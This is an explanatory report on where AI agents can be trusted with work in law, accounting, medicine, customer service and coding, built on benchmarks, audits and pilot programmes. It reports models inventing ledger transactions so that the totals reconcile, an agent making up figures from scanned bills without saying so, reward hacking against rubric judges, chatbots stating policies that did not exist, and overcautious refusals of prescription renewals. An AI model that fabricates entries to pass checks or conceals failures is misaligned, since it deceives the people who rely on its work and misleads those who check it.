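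*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a list kept by a barrister, reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that most of this year's British errors came from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals. But the same report describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search, so the prosecutor may not have meant to delegate anything to AI.

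Penalties for AI errors in court filings vary widely. One American judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion, as AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports. A federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from an insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings. That lawyer must also pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

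Lawyers are still responsible for the briefs they sign, whatever tool they used to write them. The Mata case shows that a signature gives little protection when the lawyer has not read the cases cited in the brief.

### Accounting

Companies use models to sort transactions into categories, match invoices with payments and compare the ledger with the bank statement. At the end of each month, an accountant "closes the books" by checking that every balance has an explanation and then finalizing the figures. The next month starts from those figures, so any error the accountant misses stays in the accounts.

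Suppose a company pays $3,000 a month for web hosting, which is a running cost, but the model records January's bill as a purchase of equipment. The company's costs are now $3,000 too low, and its profit and assets are $3,000 too high. The payment amount is correct, so the ledger still matches the bank statement. In February the model looks up how it treated the same supplier last time and repeats the mistake, and it does the same every month after that. By the end of December, leaving depreciation aside, profit and assets are $36,000 too high, and correcting the error means revising twelve months of accounts.

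In 2025 the software company Penrose built AccountingBench, which Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes as a test of whether popular models could close the books for a real business, using one year of its finances. Models had to work through the months in order, and their earlier decisions affected later months. By Penrose's account, the strongest models of the time, Claude 4 and Grok 4, came close to a professional accountant's figures in the first months but drifted far from them later in the year. Several others stopped before completing a single month. As unexplained differences accumulated, some models invented transactions, or used unrelated ones, to make the totals match.

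Adding false entries to pass a check is more worrying than the drift, because it hides the error. An accountant who sees that the ledger and the bank differ by $500 knows that something is wrong, but if a model adds a false payment of $500, the check passes and the accountant gets no warning. AccountingBench followed only one company, and its scores are out of date because the models it tested are now well over a year old. However, a check that a model can pass with a false entry would still be weak with a better model.

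Newer results come mostly from DualEntry, which sells accounting software and so has an interest in showing that general-purpose models need a product built around them. *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* describes the company's test, which has 101 questions on subjects such as classifying transactions, reconciling bank accounts and closing the month. Claude Opus 4.7 led the leaderboard in *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) with 79.2%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 77.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on DELEGATE-52, scored 66.0%. xAI's Grok came first in a later round but still missed about one task in six, according to *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026).

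Each question is worth about one percentage point, so only two questions separated Opus 4.7 from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 Nano, a much smaller model, also finished two questions behind GPT-5.4. The test is therefore poor at separating good models. Its questions are also independent, so a model that gets January's hosting bill wrong loses one point, and the error has no effect on February.

In FinBalance, which covers more of the process, models turn a company's source documents into journal entries, add these up into a balance sheet and look for contradictions. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* reports that leading models achieved low accuracy on the final balance sheets, which also differed considerably from the ones their own entries produced. Ordinary software can prevent the second fault by adding up the entries.

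Evidence from real use is more favourable, but it concerns accountants who work with AI. Choi and Xie, at Stanford and MIT, reported in 2025 that accountants who used AI finished their monthly statements about seven and a half days sooner than those who did not. Better-organised firms may adopt AI earlier, so the software may not have caused the whole difference. Accounting has no equivalent of Charlotin's database, because companies usually correct errors in their books privately.

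An accountant or finance manager normally approves the monthly close, and larger companies also have outside auditors. The treasurer's non-profit may have neither, so if she forwards the ledger without reading it, a donor could be the first person to check the categories.

### Medicine

Utah has gone further than most places in planning for software that prescribes without a doctor's approval. In a trial that began in January 2026, an AI system from the telehealth company Doctronic handles requests to renew existing prescriptions. State and federal law do not allow this, but Utah waived its own rules, and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

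The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the conditions. The parties signed it in October 2025 for an initial 12 months. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national database of pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a new drug or change a dose. If the information conflicts or the case looks complicated, it must pass the patient to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

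The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and statins, which lower cholesterol, even though the same memo names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins.

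Doctors' supervision decreases in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review a sample of 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the trial was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership. The published results therefore show how often doctors agreed with the software, but not what happens when it acts alone.

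In the first five months, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The system declined to renew the other 28% of requests, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions too cautious.

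For every 1,000 requests, that means about 720 recommended renewals. A first doctor would have questioned about 65 of them, and about 22 would have satisfied neither doctor. In the third phase, when doctors review a sample of 5 to 10%, they would see only one or two of those 22. Not all of the 22 would be dangerous, since a doctor may only want a recent blood pressure reading. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no known serious safety incidents and no disagreement rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

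The 97% figure uses a lenient standard, because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. But doctors also disagree among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The reviewers were all Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

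More fundamentally, high agreement doesn't prove that the renewals were safe, because the doctors judged each one from information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney disease, the pharmacy record won't reveal it, and both the doctor and the software may approve a drug that has become unsafe. The American College of Physicians also argues that agreement rates alone don't show the tool is safe to use independently.

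The number of patients is also small. If 250 patients complete the first phase without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Before the launch, the main evidence was the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%, but the consultations were for new complaints, not renewals.

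In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). The doctor's review addresses the board's objection only for the first phase of the trial.

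The state argues more persuasively in its memo that doctors covering for colleagues often approve queues of renewals with little individual review, and that Utah's pharmacists can already supply some emergency refills without asking a doctor. Patients who run out of medicine also come to harm, so refusing a renewal is not automatically the safe choice. A fair comparison would be between the software and doctors' hurried approvals. But the state also concedes that a patient's full history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the trial covers.

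Officials tightened the conditions. They proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding questions about bleeding before any renewal of certain blood thinners. The state later reported that one drug had come off the list. Officials also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that said the company could not be liable for malpractice. It is still uncertain who would pay for an error. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled the question, mostly because nobody had asked them to rule on it. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

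AI renewals would have drawbacks even if every one were correct. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see the patient and check for other problems. The doctor who wrote the original prescription may not know that Doctronic has renewed it, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

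Utah has nevertheless widened the programme. In October it approved three more trials, which cover first prescriptions for acne, further renewals and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The trials could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya (*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). For now, doctors must review every case in the acne trial (WBAP, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026).

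### Customer service

In customer service, models often answer customers directly, without an employee reading the reply first. Staff take over when the model cannot help or the customer asks for a person.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published one of the most successful results. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Customers rated the assistant about as highly as human staff. It resolved their requests in less than two minutes, down from 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. The fall in repeat enquiries is the most informative figure, because customers with unsolved problems tend to come back.

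Klarna is also the best-known company to bring staff back. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept using the assistant, and later that year said it was doing the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700 at launch. Klarna had found that software could handle most conversations, but that the rest needed more people than it had kept.

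In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It had counted the calls the bot answered without properly checking whether staff had less to do.

Suppliers of these systems usually advertise a resolution rate. In 2025, Intercom reported an average rate of about two-thirds for its agent Fin, which many companies use. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. The rate can therefore include customers who gave up in frustration, as well as those who left satisfied because they believed a wrong answer about, say, a refund deadline. Companies seldom publish how often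 their agents give wrong information, and a resolution rate doesn't measure it.

Agents have scored lower in controlled tests than in these deployments. CRMArena-Pro, which Salesforce researchers published in May 2025, tests agents on sales and service tasks in a simulated company. The best agents completed about 58% of tasks when they received everything in one message, but only about 35% when they had to ask for missing details over several messages. Real customers rarely supply everything at once. Deployed systems may still do better because many real requests, such as finding out where a parcel is, are simpler than the test's tasks.

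When a customer service chatbot misstates company policy, the error may be resolved quickly or take more than a year. In April 2025 the support bot of Cursor, a company that makes programming software, told users that a subscription covered only one device. No such policy existed. Users complained publicly, some announced that they were cancelling, and one of the company's founders soon apologised. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, but the airline refused to pay it. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. That chatbot predates ChatGPT, but the tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for what its website tells customers, whatever software produces the words.

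### How errors surface and who pays for them

| Field | When an error shows | Who bears it | Whether it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Often within weeks, when the other side looks up the citations; later or never if a real case is misdescribed | The client, the opponent and the court, as well as the lawyer | Lawyers can correct a brief, but not recover the time or their credibility |
| Accounting | At the monthly close, at an audit or never | The company, then its owners, lenders or donors | Usually, though every later month may need correction |
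| Medicine | Within hours or after months, and it may look like the illness itself | The patient | A doctor can stop the drug, but some harm is permanent |
| Customer service | Within minutes if the customer knows better, otherwise perhaps never | The customer, and the company if the customer complains | Usually, with a refund or an apology |

Of the four fields, customer service lets AI agents make the most decisions without prior approval, although these agents have not done especially well in tests. Doctors reviewed every one of Doctronic's recommendations, even though they agreed with more than 90% of them. These results measure different things, but the contrast suggests that organisations decide how much to delegate largely by how much harm a mistake would do and whether they could correct it. That is reasonable when the organisation itself bears the harm, but less reassuring in customer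 service, where a company may never hear from a customer who believed a wrong answer.

Law has an advantage over the other three fields because the opposing side has the skill and a strong motive to look for errors. This helps explain why law has thousands of known cases and accounting has few, so we can't tell from these counts which field has more errors.

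## Why coding is ahead of other knowledge work

Models are better at coding than at accounts or memos, probably mainly because programmers can find many of their own errors by running the program, which takes almost no effort. This helps both the people who use models and the companies that train them. In a legal brief, by contrast, opposing lawyers find many of the errors because they have a reason to look for them. But the training data also contains a great deal of code, programmers already have good tools for catching mistakes, and AI developers pay more attention to code than to other work. How soon other fields could catch up depends on which of these causes matters most.

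### Rewards that a program can calculate

A model first learns by predicting text that people have written. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and each attempt gets a score, called a reward. The training software adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. A reward is "verifiable" if an ordinary program can calculate it by checking the result.

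Suppose the task is to write a function that adds up a ledger's payments by category. The developer has prepared five small ledgers with known totals. The model writes eight versions of the function, and a computer runs each version on all five ledgers. Three versions get every total right and earn a reward of 1, while the other five earn 0, so the average is 0.375. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt with the average of its group. The working versions are 0.625 above the average, so the software makes the model more likely to write code like them, and it makes code like the faulty versions, which are 0.375 below the average, less likely. The process repeats with many other tasks, and nobody has to read the programs.

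*Open Rubric System* (2026) credits rewards for correct code and mathematics with showing that this kind of training can improve models at scale.

Suppose the treasurer wants a one-page memo that explains to her board why spending rose. The model can write eight drafts, but no simple program can pick the best one. The developer could pay accountants to rank them, which is slow and expensive, or ask another model to grade them. Laban and colleagues tested a model as a judge on an easier question, whether two documents have the same content. For documents of similar length, GPT 5.4's ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores from the specialised parsers. Model judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly, because these still looked much like the originals. A model trained by such a judge might get better at writing memos that only look right.

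Tests of code have faults too. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests rejected working solutions because they required a particular way of writing the code. The auditors had picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. But in a later audit of a harder set, SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's human reviewers judged 249 of 731 tasks to be broken. Automatic checks are still very useful in training because they are cheap to run and mostly right, although a faulty test can leave a correct solution unrewarded.

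### Training data and programmers' tools

The web contains a vast amount of code, often with its history. GitHub can hold a faulty program, the correction and a note explaining the change. Companies keep their ledgers private, and a published report seldom comes with its earlier drafts. Models have therefore probably been trained on many more examples of careful corrections to programs than to accounts.

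The amount of text available in a domain cannot by itself explain the results of DELEGATE-52. Recipes and fiction are plentiful on the web, yet models edited both badly. They did well with the much less common files that describe molecules.

Programmers also have tools that help them find and undo a model's errors. Version control software saves each version of a file and can show which lines differ between any two. If a model changes a payment from 1,480 to 1,840, a programmer can see the old line beside the new one and restore the old one in seconds. Someone who receives a revised spreadsheet by email usually sees only the new figures. Many software projects also run their tests automatically after every change.

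These tools help explain why programmers can delegate work to a model that makes mistakes, but they do not explain the high Python scores in the main DELEGATE-52 experiment. The models in that experiment had no tools, ran no tests and could not look up earlier versions. Either training has made models better at preserving Python, or short Python files are easier to preserve.

Other fields could use some of coding's tools. The Hack Club ledger is a plain text file, so its treasurer could put it under version control and see any amount that changed. Comparing versions would be less useful if the ledger were split into separate files by category, because every payment would appear as a deletion from one file and an addition to another.

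### Where developers direct their efforts

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to occupations in a US government database, and people who checked 90 of the matches agreed with about nine in ten. Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment.

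The researchers also estimated how much of each occupation's work is digital, since agents can't be expected to do physical work. By their estimate, 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but management accounted for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and law for 0.3%. The tests concentrated on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which together represent less than 5% of employment after weighting by their importance in each job.

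The number of public tests is only an indirect measure of what companies train their models to do. But developers use these tests to choose what to improve, so a field with few tests is likely to receive less attention. Wang and colleagues think the imbalance is due to convenience, because researchers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and have easily verifiable rewards. If so, code gets more attention partly because it can be checked. More money for legal or management tasks would then help less unless somebody also found good ways to grade them.

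### Code and prose, or checkable and uncheckable work

GPT 5.2 did slightly better with repetitive, symbol-heavy documents. Laban and colleagues also found lower scores where the vocabulary was more varied, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18). These features may help explain why code is easier than prose, but a comparison of the five groups of fields shows that they leave a lot unexplained.

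| Group | Score after one round trip | Similarity to prose | Repetition | Digits and symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | 97.3% | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Code and configuration | 95.6% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Creative work and media | 94.4% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Structured records | 91.5% | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Everyday documents | 89.9% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Similarity to prose is based on the share of words like "the" and "of", and ordinary prose scores about 1. Repetition is the share of five-word sequences that occur more than once. The last column is the share of characters that are neither letters nor spaces.

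Code is no denser in digits and symbols than everyday documents, yet it scored nearly six points higher. The creative documents are the closest to prose, but they scored higher than the structured records. The results therefore don't divide simply between code and prose.

The results fit somewhat better with a divide between work that a program can check and work that it can't. Models did well with chess records and database schemas, where a program can check whether each move is legal or whether a database accepts the schema. No program can check whether a short story still works after an edit. Laban and colleagues also link their results to earlier findings that models do best where developers can define verifiable rewards.

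But a program can also check many features of a ledger or an earnings statement, such as whether the figures add up, and models still damaged these documents. Agents' Last Exam poses a similar problem for this explanation. Ordinary software can grade nearly all of its tasks, yet average scores ranged from less than 25% in education to about 85% in the strongest fields.

Coding may be ahead mainly because people have built automatic checks for it and trained models with them. Programmers had written millions of tests for their own purposes, which AI developers could reuse, while nobody had a comparable stock of tests for textile patterns. This explanation is an inference, since companies rarely disclose which tasks they train on. If it is right, training a model on thousands of ledger edits with automatic checks should raise its ledger scores towards its Python scores. DELEGATE-52 could supply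 such checks, and Laban and colleagues describe their work as a way of creating verifiable rewards for many fields.

Most jobs also contain both kinds of work. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a training method in which ordinary code checks any requirement that has a definite answer, such as a date, and a language model judges the rest. In the treasurer's memo, code could confirm that the total matches the ledger, but deciding whether the memo answers the board's real concern would still require judgment.

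### Agents that turn office work into programs

If an agent does office work by writing programs, some of its coding skill should carry over. Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford tested this in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), an earlier study with the same lead author as the benchmark count. They gave 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design to 48 freelancers, three per task, and to four agents. Two agents were the commercial products ChatGPT Agent and Manus. The other two used OpenHands, an open-source harness, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Sonnet 4.

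The agents used code in 93.8% of their work, even to design logos and slides. A freelancer might prepare a chart in Excel and paste it into PowerPoint, while an agent would write code to produce both files. At a higher level, agents and people still shared 83% of their steps.

The agents were much faster and cheaper than the freelancers but less reliable. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. Freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 for OpenHands with GPT-4o and $2.39 for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and the cost figures leave out the time someone would need to find the failures.

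In one task, an agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in an Excel file without mentioning the problem. A program can export invented figures without errors, so turning an office task into code makes the work checkable only if someone has the right answer to compare it with.

The researchers suggest dividing tasks by how easily a program can do them. Agents are best suited to jobs that a program can do easily, such as cleaning a spreadsheet. A program can in principle draw a logo, but it isn't obvious how to write one that does, and reading a scanned bill depends on the agent's vision, which may fail. In one trial, a person found the right files for an agent that was stuck, and the agent then completed the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

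The study found that freelancers who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster, while those who let it do the whole task worked 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and correct the results. But the evidence for the slowdown is weak because it comes from about three of the 48 recordings. About a quarter of the recordings involved AI, and a quarter of those involved full automation. The study dates from 2025, so its speeds and success rates are a poor guide to current products. The invented bills are still a warning about the method, because better code would not have made the scans readable.

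### Building software over several stages

In DELEGATE-52, a model passed the Python tasks by returning existing files intact. Software development also requires adding features that nobody planned for. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an agent must extend the code it wrote earlier.

In one problem, an agent has to build a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and later stages add more complex searches, automatic corrections and three more languages. An agent that builds the rules of Python into every part of the tool will have to rewrite much of it at the second stage. As in DELEGATE-52, each stage starts in a new session with whatever the previous one left.

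The agent never sees the tests. A stage counts as strictly solved only if the code passes all the new tests and all those from earlier stages. A more lenient score ignores the earlier tests, and the most lenient counts only the core tests, which cover functions that the instructions explicitly describe. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* included these results in November 2026:

| Model | Strictly solved | New tests only | Core tests only |
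|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest strict score, but it solved only three more stages than GPT-5.5 (32 vs. 29). None of the 15 models in the original paper completed a whole problem.

The strict scores are low partly because the researchers dropped problems that leading agents could solve in one attempt, and because a single case missed at the second stage can make every later stage fail. A working programmer would hear about the fault from a user and fix it. The researchers also didn't ask human programmers to solve the problems under the same conditions. Judging by the scores on core tests, agents can usually deliver the main functions, but the strict scores suggest that someone has to look for the remaining faults before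 building on the code.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured whether the code became harder to maintain. They define a function's "mass" as the number of independent paths through it multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. "Erosion" is the share of the total mass in functions with more than 10 paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the program's other ten functions each have 4 paths and 25 lines, their combined mass is also 200, so erosion is 50%.

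Erosion increased during 77% of the runs because agents tended to add new conditions to functions that were already complicated. The agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in 473 human-written Python projects and contained 2.3 times as much redundant material. Asking for clean code made the first version better but did not slow the later decline.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* shows a similar difference between correct code and good code. It tests agents on features and repairs from 12 open-source projects. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 61.8% of the tasks correctly, but only 39.3% when the code also had to be concise, follow the project's conventions and compare well with an expert's solution. More than a third of its correct solutions failed on quality. Language models judged the quality, though the researchers had calibrated the pass marks against human reviewers.

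### Whether maintainers accept agents' code

Open-source projects offer evidence of whether the people responsible for maintaining code accept agents' work. A programmer or agent proposes a change in a "pull request", which the project's maintainers merge or reject. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that maintainers merged 68.2% of agents' requests in the best of four periods of the projects' development. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which maintainers merged requests made with Claude Code less often than human-written requests from the same people and projects. Comparing requests from the same people largely rules out the possibility that the gap arose because less experienced programmers used agents.

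But a rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 requests by hand and concluded that outcomes alone are not enough to judge agents. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), only 35.7% of rejected requests in one study showed a clear failure by the agent. Maintainers may reject a request because someone else has already fixed the problem, or never get round to reviewing it.

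A merge is also weak evidence of quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' requests had no record of human review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that acceptance was a weak indicator of the code's later quality in a study of 1,210 merged repairs.

A better measure is how often maintainers later undo a change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 37,623 requests and reports that maintainers undid 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex, about half the human rate. Code from the five agents combined was also less likely than human code to contain certain warning signs of poor security, such as a password written into the program. These results are more favourable than those from SlopCodeBench, perhaps because many requests are small changes to projects that people designed. The requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they are weak evidence of whether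 maintainers would accept more ambitious work from current agents.

### Whether the gap is growing

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Its main evidence comes from agents' attempts at AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

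*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study from AI as Normal Technology, describes how the agents failed. They proposed research directions that impressed the reviewers but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When automated reviews found weaknesses, the agents added caveats to their papers instead of changing their approach. They also stopped before spending half of their budget for calls to AI models.

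The researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting rapid self-improvement by AI, that two papers are a small sample, and that the reviewers knew an AI had written the results. The study is good evidence that agents can be strong engineers and weak researchers in the same project. It can't show that the gap is growing, because that would require measuring it at different times.

The opposing case is that developers can train models on open-ended work by breaking "good" into written criteria, known as a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes essential, important and optional criteria, as well as pitfalls to avoid. For the treasurer's memo, a rubric might look like this:

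| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct increase in spending | Essential | 5 |
| Explains that a conference caused it | Important | 3 |
| Fits on one page | Optional | 1 |
| Blames lower donations, which do not affect spending | Pitfall | −2 |

A language model decides whether each criterion applies. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward as the total weight of the good criteria met and the pitfalls avoided, divided by the total of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. A memo that gives the right figure but no explanation scores (5 + 1 + 2)/11, or 0.73. The training software can then compare eight drafts the same way it compared eight programs.

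A memo that gets the figure wrong but does everything else well still earns 6 of 11 points, or 0.55, although no treasurer could use it. The judge can also make mistakes, and training will teach a model to exploit any consistent ones. For instance, the Center for AI Safety's automatic judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human judges did.

There is some evidence that rubrics work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, cites an experiment in which a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards beat either kind alone. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a small model on about 320 prompts, which raised its average training score from 0.774 to 0.825 before the score fell again. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some factual criteria remained unmet. This is worrying for anyone who plans to delegate without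 checking, because factual errors are harder to suspect in a better-written memo. But the result comes from one small, cheap experiment, and large developers can afford better judges and many more examples.

Recent scores don't clearly support either side. On SlopCodeBench, where software grades every stage, the best strict score has hardly changed since GPT-5.5. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge mostly creative work, the best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months, though the agents also got more time and better software. If the gap between coding and other work were growing, we would expect the opposite pattern.

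Comparing scores across different tests is even less informative. In November 2026, Snorkel AI listed best scores of 46.0% on a set of legal tasks and 16.6% on a set of multi-file code changes. The designers of each test choose how hard to make it, so these scores don't show that models are better at law than at coding. To measure a trend in the gap, someone would have to give successive models the same mixture of verifiable and open-ended tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan's team plans to repeat its research test regularly with newer models, which would at least provide a second measurement for open-ended tasks.

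## Reliability over many runs and the cost of irreversible mistakes

Most of the scores so far are averages over many tasks. If an agent scores 90%, the treasurer can expect it to do about nine jobs in ten correctly. She can't tell from the score whether it will get her own monthly job right every time, or how much harm a failure would cause.

### The chance that every attempt succeeds

Suppose an agent succeeds at a job with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which researchers call pass^k, is

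pass^k = *p*ᵏ

An agent with a 90% success rate has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts, and is almost certain (1 − 0.1⁸) to succeed on at least one. A programmer who can run eight attempts through a set of tests needs only one to pass, but a treasurer who forwards eight jobs unread needs all of them to be right. To have a 90% chance of that, she would need an agent that succeeds 98.7% of the time.

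Attempts are often not independent, because the cause of one failure is still there the next time. If an agent misreads a ledger's date format in January, it will probably misread it again in February. In the extreme case, an agent with a 90% average always handles the same nine ledgers in ten correctly and always fails on the tenth. If it repeats each job eight times, 90% of the ledgers are handled correctly every time, and the treasurers responsible for the other 10% get eight bad results each.

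The 43% still applies to a treasurer who hands over eight unrelated jobs picked at random, since each has a one in ten chance of being a kind the agent can't do.

Attempts can also affect one another directly, as in the repeated hosting-bill error. Whether or not failures are linked, an agent that succeeds on 90% of jobs will fail 0.8 times in eight jobs on average. If failures are independent, a series of eight jobs with any failures contains 1.4 on average. If all eight jobs succeed or fail together, a series with any failures contains eight. Linked failures therefore affect fewer series but do more damage to each, although a single careful check is more likely to reveal them.

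### Whether reliability has kept pace with capability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure reliability separately from average success. The Princeton researchers divide it into four properties:

- Consistency: the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, the data changes format or a tool fails.
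- Predictability: its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded.
- Safety: it seldom breaks the rules, and does little harm when it does.

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of tasks. The 165 GAIA tasks require web research and work with files. The τ-bench tasks simulate an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and made tools fail at random.

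Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, while average success rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

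Their measure of consistency makes the lack of progress look somewhat worse than it is. For a task with success rate *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04, but five failures also score 1. If an old model always failed a task and a new one solves it three times in five, the consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0.04, even though users are better off. The researchers reasonably wanted a measure that did not simply reward success, but anyone choosing an agent would learn more from the share of tasks it completed all five times.

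The overall score also leaves out safety, where the researchers did find clear progress. The newest models broke τ-bench's rules much less often than older ones, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

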